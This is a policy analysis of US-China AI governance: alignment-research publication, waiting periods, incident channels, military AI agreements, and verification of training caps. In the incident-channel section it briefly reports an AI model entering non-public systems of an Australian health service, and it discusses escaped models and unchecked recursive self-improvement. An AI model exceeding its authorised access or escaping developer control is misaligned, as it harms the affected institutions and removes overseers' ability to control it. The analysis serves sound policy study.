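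Publishing alignment methods can still be worthwhile if China is a rival, because a rival does not want to lose control of its own AI either. Suppose a published method would cut the chance that a powerful Chinese system causes a catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, and that China will build such a system with probability 0.3 if it is sincere and 0.9 if it is a rival. With D at 100, the benefit of publication is 1.5 if China is sincere and 4.5 if it is a rival. If the method also saves Chinese developers a month of work, the harm is 1 if China is sincere and 3 if it is a rival, which is less than the benefit in both cases. If it saves them two months, the harm doubles and exceeds the benefit in both cases. Laboratories could therefore publish most methods for controlling models and hold back the few that would also make models much more capable.

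Government expertise has fewer drawbacks. Officials who can evaluate models can check American companies, assess Chinese systems and advise negotiators. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that an endorsement by national leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through on decisions. It adds that Washington replaces much of its senior staff whenever an administration changes. The government would have to compete with AI companies for people, but a few dozen specialists would cost little relative to the importance of the decisions they would inform.

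Research on verification methods is different because much of its value depends on an agreement that may never exist. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by American and Chinese researchers, argues that verification could make more cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. The methods take time to develop and test, so a government that waits for a political opening may have nothing ready.

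The scores from the earlier comparison of racing and hedging give a rough value for having verification methods ready. With a sincere China, the hedge scored 70 and racing 30, so a verified deal would be worth 40 points more than a race. If there is a one-in-five chance that politics will ever allow such a deal, having the methods ready is worth 8 points. Against a rival, racing scored slightly higher than the hedge, so the methods would be worth nothing. If doing the research takes 0.5 points off the score, it is worthwhile when the chance that China is sincere is above about 6 percent. It would also be worthwhile against a rival if American regulators used the same methods to check American companies.

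A May 2026 RAND paper starts from the premise that the United States benefits from preserving the possibility of later engagement with China, and it proposes five lines of effort to guide contingency planning, according to Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026). An official could accept that premise while believing China is a rival today, because Chinese leaders might change their minds or be replaced. Verification research and trained government staff would both help keep later engagement possible. Officials who have prepared for a deal may be too eager to sign one, so preparation should include deciding when to refuse.

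### The hard case: making companies wait

The other two principles in Amodei's proposal would slow AI development. One would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk, following a defined administrative process. The other would require companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

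Suppose a laboratory finishes a model on March 1. Without a 60-day waiting period, it could immediately use the model to write code and design experiments for its successor. With one, the researchers would keep using their previous model until April 30 and could study the new one in the meantime. Work on the successor would continue, and Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the best model already in use would be only slightly behind the new one.

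The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may be possible soon. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times saw the gap between this wait and Amodei's 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure.

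The main objection to any delay is that China would use the time. Bessent told an audience on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A waiting period is much milder than a pause, but it still gives up some of the US lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If the United States lost two months of its lead, the wait would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points to be worthwhile with a sincere China, and by at least 6 against a rival. If the risk starts at 10 percent, as in the earlier examples, an official could reasonably believe that the wait would cut it to 8 percent but doubt that it would cut it to 4.

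The lead might shrink by less than two months, however, if Chinese laboratories are fast followers that learn from American models, because a slower American frontier would slow them too. If they lost one month for every two that American laboratories lost, the loss from waiting would fall to 1 and 3. An American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory that got access to a newly released model through a middleman, so a company could end up selling a model that it was not yet allowed to use for its own research. Delaying the release for the same period would prevent this, but at a higher commercial cost.

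How much each lost month matters also depends on the length of the lead. A two-month delay may hardly matter if the lead is 18 months, but could let China overtake if it is only three. The agency in charge could shorten the wait if a Chinese laboratory was about to catch up. Longer waits depend more on what China does. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an international agreement.

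Sacks also has an objection that has little to do with China. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit its leading firms. He argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but the makers of small custom models cannot. A $10 million audit, for example, would take 0.1 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $50 million one. In October Sacks also criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and he warned that it would eventually apply to most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

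He has a good point about the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers more companies every year, including many far from the frontier. Congress could instead set the limit at perhaps a tenth of the largest current training run, so it rose with the frontier. That would leave out small models, which safety advocates also worry about because people can download them and strip out their safeguards. The charge of capture is weaker against the waiting period, which would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors. A startup adapting somebody else's model would rarely have a new frontier model to set aside.

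The power to block a model could set the US back by an amount that is hard to predict. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of risk assessment is immature. If the agency used it rarely and explained its reasons, the setback would be small whether or not China takes catastrophic risk seriously. If the agency often blocked models wrongly, the effect could be closer to the US pausing alone.

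Congress had passed none of these measures by early December. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in September. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that a new law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Testing and incident reporting are therefore more likely to pass than a long mandatory wait, and they depend on fewer assumptions about China.

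| Measure | Rating | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses against cyberattack and biological misuse | No-regret | They work against any attacker and cause no delay |
| Incident reporting | No-regret | Reports stay confidential until the company has repaired the flaw |
| Testing before internal use and release | No-regret | Testers seal off their systems and start during training |
| Basic security for model weights | No-regret | It stops many kinds of thief and threatens nobody |
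| Government expertise | No-regret | It is cheap and useful for both regulation and diplomacy |
| Alignment research | No-regret | Laboratories hold back the few results that add a lot of capability |
| The strictest weight security | Low-regret | It could slow American researchers |
| Research on verification methods | Low-regret | It pays most if an agreement becomes possible |
| Power to block risky models | Low-regret | The agency uses it rarely and under clear rules |
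| A 14-day wait | Low-regret | It gives up little of the lead but also buys little time |
| A 60-to-90-day wait | Low-regret with a long lead, otherwise dependent on China | The cost rises sharply if China is close behind |
| A pause or a wait of many months | Dependent on China | A rival could overtake while American laboratories waited |

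## Which narrow agreements are worth having even if China complies in bad faith?

A government that only wants an advantage can sign an agreement and follow just the parts that are easy or that others can see. That would ruin an unverified pause, but some agreements are useful even with such a partner. For example, rules for how warships pass each other prevent collisions even if each navy expects to fight the other one day.

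### Four tests

Suppose an agreement is worth b to the United States if China keeps it and costs c if China cheats. If h is the chance that China keeps it, signing is worthwhile when

hb > (1 − h)c, or h > c / (b + c)

This threshold was about 41 percent for the unverified pause compared earlier with racing. Suppose a hotline gains only 2 points if China uses it honestly and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. Washington then needs to be about 5 percent confident that China will use it honestly, so an official who is almost sure that China is a rival could still support the hotline.

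Agreements with such a low threshold tend to pass four tests:

1. The United States loses little if China cheats.
2. Breaches show, or they do not matter.
3. The agreement transfers no important capability.
4. Keeping the agreement serves each side's own interest.

If cheating would cause only a small loss, c starts low. Officials should count only the harm that the agreement itself adds. If China promises to keep humans in charge of its drones and then doesn't, the promise has hurt the United States only if American forces held back or prepared less because of it. If breaches are visible, c doesn't grow, because Washington can stop complying before China gains much. Capability transfers need a separate test because they are permanent. Even if the United States leaves the agreement, Chinese engineers will still know the techniques they learned. Self-interest raises h, since even an instrumental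 rival usually keeps promises that suit it.

An agreement can pass all four tests by requiring almost nothing. Passing means the agreement is safe to sign, but its benefits may still be small.

### The incident channel

In Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent describes the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September as a way for each country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. For example, if a Chinese lab's model broke into an American hospital network, Beijing would be expected to tell Washington.

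One possible template for a US-China warning channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, created under a 1987 US-Soviet agreement. The American and Russian centers still exchange arms control messages around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) suggests that agreeing on short, standard messages could push governments to settle technical and organizational questions in advance. But while a government knows about its own missile tests, private companies own the frontier models, and some of this year's break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. Washington can't warn Beijing about an escape it hasn't heard of, so the channel depends on domestic incident reporting.

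As of November 17, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society describes the drawbacks of several American candidates to staff it. The Treasury leads the talks but has few people to spare. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing models but has no power over their release. The National Security Agency has expertise and influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with China. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks either. The best arrangement might be a duty office in each capital, with model testers on call and a direct line to someone who can give orders.

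Deciding what counts as an incident is also hard. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model was American, but the victim was in a third country and China suffered no obvious harm. Reporting every such case may produce so many messages that officials stop reading them carefully, but if each country reported only damage to the other, Beijing would hear about an escaped model too late to protect itself. A sensible rule might cover any unauthorized entry into the other country's systems and any escape that the developer has not yet contained.

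The channel would be most valuable when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. With a call, the first country could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. A mistake of this kind could be disastrous because, as Al-Sayed points out, the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks.

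A rival could also abuse the channel by ordering an attack and then calling to say it was an accident. Suppose American officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. If China would call after 80 percent of accidents and 40 percent of the attacks it had ordered, a call should raise their confidence in an accident to 67 percent. Now suppose the caller had to give details that Americans could check, such as which servers ran the model and when the operators shut it down. If China could do this after 80 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, a call with those details should raise their confidence to 89 percent. The alert should therefore contain facts that are hard to fake but leave out how the model got in, because that could reveal an unrepaired flaw.

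China may also fail to call or answer. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a balloon that the United States accused China of using to spy. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the existing hotlines are far too slow to stop a crisis from escalating and might not survive a war.

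American officials should be careful about drawing conclusions when China doesn't call after an incident. If China would call within an hour after 10 percent of accidents and 5 percent of deliberate attacks, officials who were initially 50 percent confident that an incident was an accident should still be 49 percent confident after an hour without a call.

Even with these weaknesses, the channel is worth having. A rival that cooperated only out of self-interest would report the accidents it expected Washington to trace back to it, in order to avoid retaliation, and would hide the rest. The hidden accidents would leave the United States no worse off than it would be without a channel, as long as nobody in Washington took a month without reports as proof of safety.

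### Human control of weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Five years of unofficial talks run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University laid the groundwork, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. In a briefing published before the September summit, Asia Society called the statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

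In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up almost nothing by agreeing to this, because American leaders don't want software to start a nuclear war. China's leaders have a similar interest in keeping control of their own weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's launch systems, so a breach would probably stay secret. If China let software launch its missiles, that would be extremely dangerous, but no more dangerous than if Biden and Xi had never issued the statement.

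China could also comply in full and leave much of the danger in place, because the statement covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems that inform it. The decision would still be under human control if a commander had five minutes to react to a false alarm from an AI system. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The main concern in those writings was false negatives, such as a warning system missing a real attack, while American military analysts had different priorities.

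The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after the November 2026 summit is harder to judge because his descriptions of it varied. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. If it only requires humans to approve the start of a major military operation, the United States gives up nothing it wanted to do. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne, and he is probably right if the agreement is this narrow.

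A promise that humans would approve every strike would be much riskier. If China cheated, American drones would wait for permission while Chinese drones fired at once, and an observer could hardly tell whether a person had approved a shot. China would also have a strong reason to cheat. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

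Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" so they can't use the same words for very different levels of autonomy. A definition would help even if China is insincere, because American commanders would know what they had promised and could refuse terms that put them at a disadvantage.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a similar rule for cyberattacks, under which only humans could start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The United States already has good reasons to leave such decisions to humans. A breach would be hard to prove, but a government that had accepted the rule could no longer blame its software for an attack without admitting that it had lost control.

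### Criminals and terrorists

The US and Chinese governments' interests overlap most on preventing misuse of AI by people who work for neither of them. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the countries would set up a protocol to keep such people from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In an interview with his Brookings colleague Hass, Kyle Chan suggests that such a protocol could include shared, nonbinding guidelines to reduce "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the country whose models have the weakest safeguards (Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*). He also suggests that the governments could exchange limited information about attempted misuse, including examples of prompts, patterns of behavior and the kinds of people involved.

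China's self-interest in cooperating is strongest on biological weapons. Terrorists can't confine an engineered disease to one country, so even a China that wanted to defeat the United States would have reason to stop them. Its self-interest is weaker on cyberattacks, because a state can use criminal hackers or tolerate them as long as they attack foreigners. Asia Society also considers cyber issues particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure, and suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss first. The US government has some experience with these risks, because the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024.

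Some information would be unsafe to share. A prompt that got past a model's safeguards could show the recipient how to do the same, and Beijing could label a dissident a terrorist and ask for the person's account records. American officials could describe the method once the developer had blocked it, and leave out users' names.

ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recommends starting with exchanges of information that require little and moving up to real technical and political cooperation. Washington would need to apply the tests again at each stage, because the gains from cheating could increase as the exchanges grew.

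### When sharing safety adds to danger

Helping a rival make its technology safer can be in a country's own interest. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

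Washington later refused to share the locks with Pakistan. According to RAND, American officials feared that Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could increase the overall risk. If a lock halves the chance that any one weapon causes an accident, but its owner responds by keeping three times as many weapons ready to fire, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

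The same thing could happen with AI. If an American technique made Chinese models more reliable, the Chinese military might put them into systems where it had previously considered them too risky. The models would fail less often in each use but could cause more accidents in total, and China would become a stronger military competitor.

Many safety techniques also make AI more useful, which is less of a problem with a lock. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it works equally well for teaching Communist Party ideology. China's researchers will probably discover most such techniques anyway, so secrecy may only delay them. RAND thinks a delay of a few months could still matter if AI progress becomes much faster.

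*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) offers a more systematic way to decide what to share. It considers the risks mentioned earlier (dangerous capabilities, leaks of sensitive information and chances to do harm) and adds the risk that joint work would help a rival catch up. It applies these criteria to four areas and classes two as easier and two as harder, without giving scores.

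| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A partner shapes the standard to suit itself | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable models | Harder |
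| Evaluations | Testing models together for hacking ability | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models | Harder |

Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. Work on verification methods can be limited to confirming claims a developer has already made, and the partners can do it openly and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. Evaluations are harder because testers try to bring out everything a model can do, and their techniques can also be used to improve models. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, began as a way of getting better answers, and developers later built it into some of their systems. This sorting considers only the risks of cooperation, so one of the two harder areas might still be worth pursuing if the benefits were large enough.

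This appears to conflict with Bessent's plans. He expects the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) also wants the two countries to start with how to test for extreme risks. It notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed such tests and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

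The governments could avoid much of the conflict by comparing only their procedures, such as when to test a model, who should see the results and which findings should delay a release. They would withhold their test questions and their techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The United States might learn from China's procedures, because all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, according to RAND. China could hand over impressive documents and ignore them at home, so Washington should keep testing Chinese models itself.

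| Agreement | Loss if China cheats | Do breaches show or matter? | Capability transferred | China's own interest in keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Small | Often hidden, but the US is no worse off | None if alerts omit the method | Strong if Washington could trace the incident |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost none | Hidden, but the US gives up nothing | None | Strong |
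| Human approval of major operations | Small | Hidden, but the US gives up little | None | Strong |
| Human approval of every strike | Large | Hidden and important | None | Weak |
| Action against biological misuse | Small | Partly hidden, but US defenses continue | Small if prompts stay secret | Strong |
| Exchange of testing procedures | Small | Partly visible in US tests of Chinese models | Small | Moderate |
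| Exchange of detailed hacking tests | Large | Hidden and important | Possibly large | Weak |

### Two agreements from 1972

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days in the Sea of Japan. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972, each navy promised to stay clear of the other's formations, signal its intentions and stop simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints.

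The agreement passes all four tests. It did not limit how many ships either country could build or require anyone to share technology. A captain could see a breach from the bridge and report it, and no captain wanted an accident that could sink his own ship. The annual meetings continued even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions, such as in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own.

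The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature a month before the naval agreement. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then expanded its program in secret, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Defectors later described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

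The United States sacrificed little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Richard Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969. But Soviet leaders saw military value in cheating, and they could hide it for years while the danger to other countries grew. An unverified cap on training frontier models would have the same weaknesses and would also require a real American sacrifice, so a cap would need inspections.

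The incident channel is closer to the naval agreement, except that breaches are harder to see. A laboratory may be the only party that knows its model has escaped, whereas both captains know when their ships have collided.

The United States and China already have a version of the naval arrangement. They signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998, and their navies met under it in Shanghai from November 18 to 20 this year, just after Washington tightened its chip controls. They reviewed rules for encounters at sea and in the air and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue on AI that draws on this experience. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular,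 the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Politics can still disrupt even these talks, as when China canceled a round in August 2022 to protest then-House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

### Complacency and contact

A symbolic agreement can do harm by making people feel safer than they are. After a friendly summit, Congress might see less need to fund cyber defenses or vaccine research, and officials might explain away signs of cheating to protect the talks. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 to the United States but might lead Congress to cut defenses worth 20. If the chance of that cut is above 5 percent, signing does more harm than good, even if China complies fully.

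R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* raises a different concern, that talks will drift toward enforceable limits on American companies, which could help other countries catch up. It recommends talking to China about crisis management and military AI but signing nothing, and notes that the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. This advice would prevent a bad treaty, but it would also rule out written definitions. The confusion over what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI shows the drawback of leaving agreements unwritten. A short text on which incidents to report would not limit any American company's research.

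Supporters of engagement reply that people who have never spoken can't start cooperating in the middle of a crisis. The Washington-Moscow hotline came soon after the Cuban missile crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces it to an American working paper of December 1962 on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication. RAND found that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. Sullivan wrote that nothing can substitute for direct contact between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first".

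The unanswered calls of 2023 are strong evidence that contacts can fail when they are most needed, but they do not show that contacts cause complacency. American officials learned from the episode that they could not rely on the military hotline. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officials from the two militaries have since met, on November 2 and 3, and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate.

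The better policy is to accept the narrow agreements and keep funding defenses in case China breaks them. Washington and Beijing could also test the incident channel without notice and record how long each side takes to answer. If the Chinese office regularly took six hours, American officials would know before a crisis that they could not count on a quick reply.

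## Could a limit on frontier AI be verified in time to respond to cheating?

A cap on training would need verification, because China could otherwise cheat in secret, and the checks would have to work quickly. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the model is finished and copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

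### What inspectors would have to find out

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train models above a certain size. Each country would declare its large data centers and what it used them for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job of checking those declarations into four parts. Inspectors would need to confirm that:

- the declared work happened as described
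- the declared work followed the rules
- the declared data centers did no other large-scale work
- the country had no large undeclared data centers

A government that wanted to evade the limit would cheat in whichever part inspectors checked worst. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations in the first three parts but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, they would have about a 20 percent chance of catching a careful cheat.

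These checks cover work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months, but not small research projects, which could slowly make the limit useless by finding better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that had once taken 10²⁴.

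Those two numbers are the thresholds in their draft agreement, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research that advances frontier AI, possibly for decades. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted computing, so companies had already exceeded the limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead and that no government is ready to sign it.

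The research ban would be the hardest part to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models required less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want more computing power to test theirs. Inspectors could review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, which would stop the researchers from using monitored data centers to scale up their discoveries.

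For now, research also needs rare human experts, probably tens of thousands of them worldwide. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the work by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but few people, which would make undeclared data centers an even bigger problem.

### Which methods are ready

| Method | What it could reveal | Ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
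| Declaring and tracking chips | Where large stocks of chips are | Partly | Many existing chips would be hard to trace |
| Inspecting data centers | Whether a site matches its declaration | Partly | Inspectors must know that the site exists |
| Security features in chips | What each chip did | No | Current features are not secure enough |
| Network monitors | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
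| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether chips did more work than declared | No | The results are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Yes | Nobody knows how many people would speak honestly |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Yes | The evidence may be uncertain or impossible to share |

Security features in chips could provide the most detailed evidence. A suitable chip would sign a record of each job, showing which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips or the next generation will be secure enough for this. Engineers usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

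Inspectors could monitor existing chips with separate devices. A network monitor would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a power meter would help show whether the chips were doing undeclared work. Inspectors could also repeat random pieces of a training run on their own computers and compare the results. However, precise coverage might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Researchers also have not fully worked out how to tell from outside what a chip is doing.

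Verification methods that rely on people need much less preparation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar program for AI could also offer asylum to whistleblowers' families. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 95 percent if 300 people know, roughly the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, and 26 percent if 30 people know. The chance for each person might be far below 1 percent in China, where the state could watch a secret project's staff closely.

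Governments have long used inspections and intelligence to check compliance. Full-time government inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and other technical means. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

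An agreement signed in the next year or so would have to rely on these older methods, since Scher still lists monitoring chip use among the methods that need substantial research. The older methods would probably be much better at detecting misuse of a huge declared data center than at finding a small hidden one.

### How long would a country have to respond?

The response window is the time a country has to act before a breach harms it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how this window would change during a pause. Gan's model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The numbers are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts.

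The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up ideas the leader has already worked out. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because it has less left to learn. In a simplified example, the leader stops when the follower is 30 units behind. Each month, the follower gains 1 unit from its own research and closes another 13 percent of the remaining gap through diffusion. At first it gains about 5 units a month, and at that rate it would catch up in six months. But by the time the gap is down to 15 units, it gains only about 3 a month, so catching up takes about 12 months.

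Gan's full model also starts with 12 months because Gan fitted it to that figure from the scenario. For the model to fit that figure, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at first.

Now suppose both countries pause work on more capable models but continue safety research. They also keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. If it waits a year, it has four times the computing power and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader then has less than half as long to notice and respond, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

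Gan combines this with a game in which each country decides whether to cheat. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the waiting country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.

Let P be the chance of discovery within the window. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2P, so it doesn't pay if P is at least 32 percent. If discoveries arrive at an average rate of m a month and the window is w months long, P is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause instead of a race. An agreement is possible only if

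27 × 0.383 / w ≤ 1.5, or w ≥ 6.9 months

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost needed to deter cheating | Most each country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The next table shows how other assumptions change that date.

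| Assumption | Last month when an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 18.9 |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

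Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the value of keeping the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. With half-price monitoring, month 31.8 is the latest date the model allows, because the planned pause lasts 36 months and after month 31.8 it would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

The row on equal computing power is the most worrying for the United States and China. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months. In the main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7 percent of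 the leader's computing power. Chinese laboratories can probably do better, so 12 months may be too optimistic.

### Does the answer depend on China's intentions?

China's intentions affect how tempting cheating is. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs. If China were instead an instrumental rival that valued a successful secret advance at 5 rather than 3.2, Washington would need a 63 percent chance of discovering it in time and a window of about 18 months, which is longer than the window ever is in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would then make an agreement possible for roughly the first 11 months. If China valued the advance at only 2.6, a 6 percent chance of discovery would be enough. Better monitoring can therefore make up for some, but not all, uncertainty about China.

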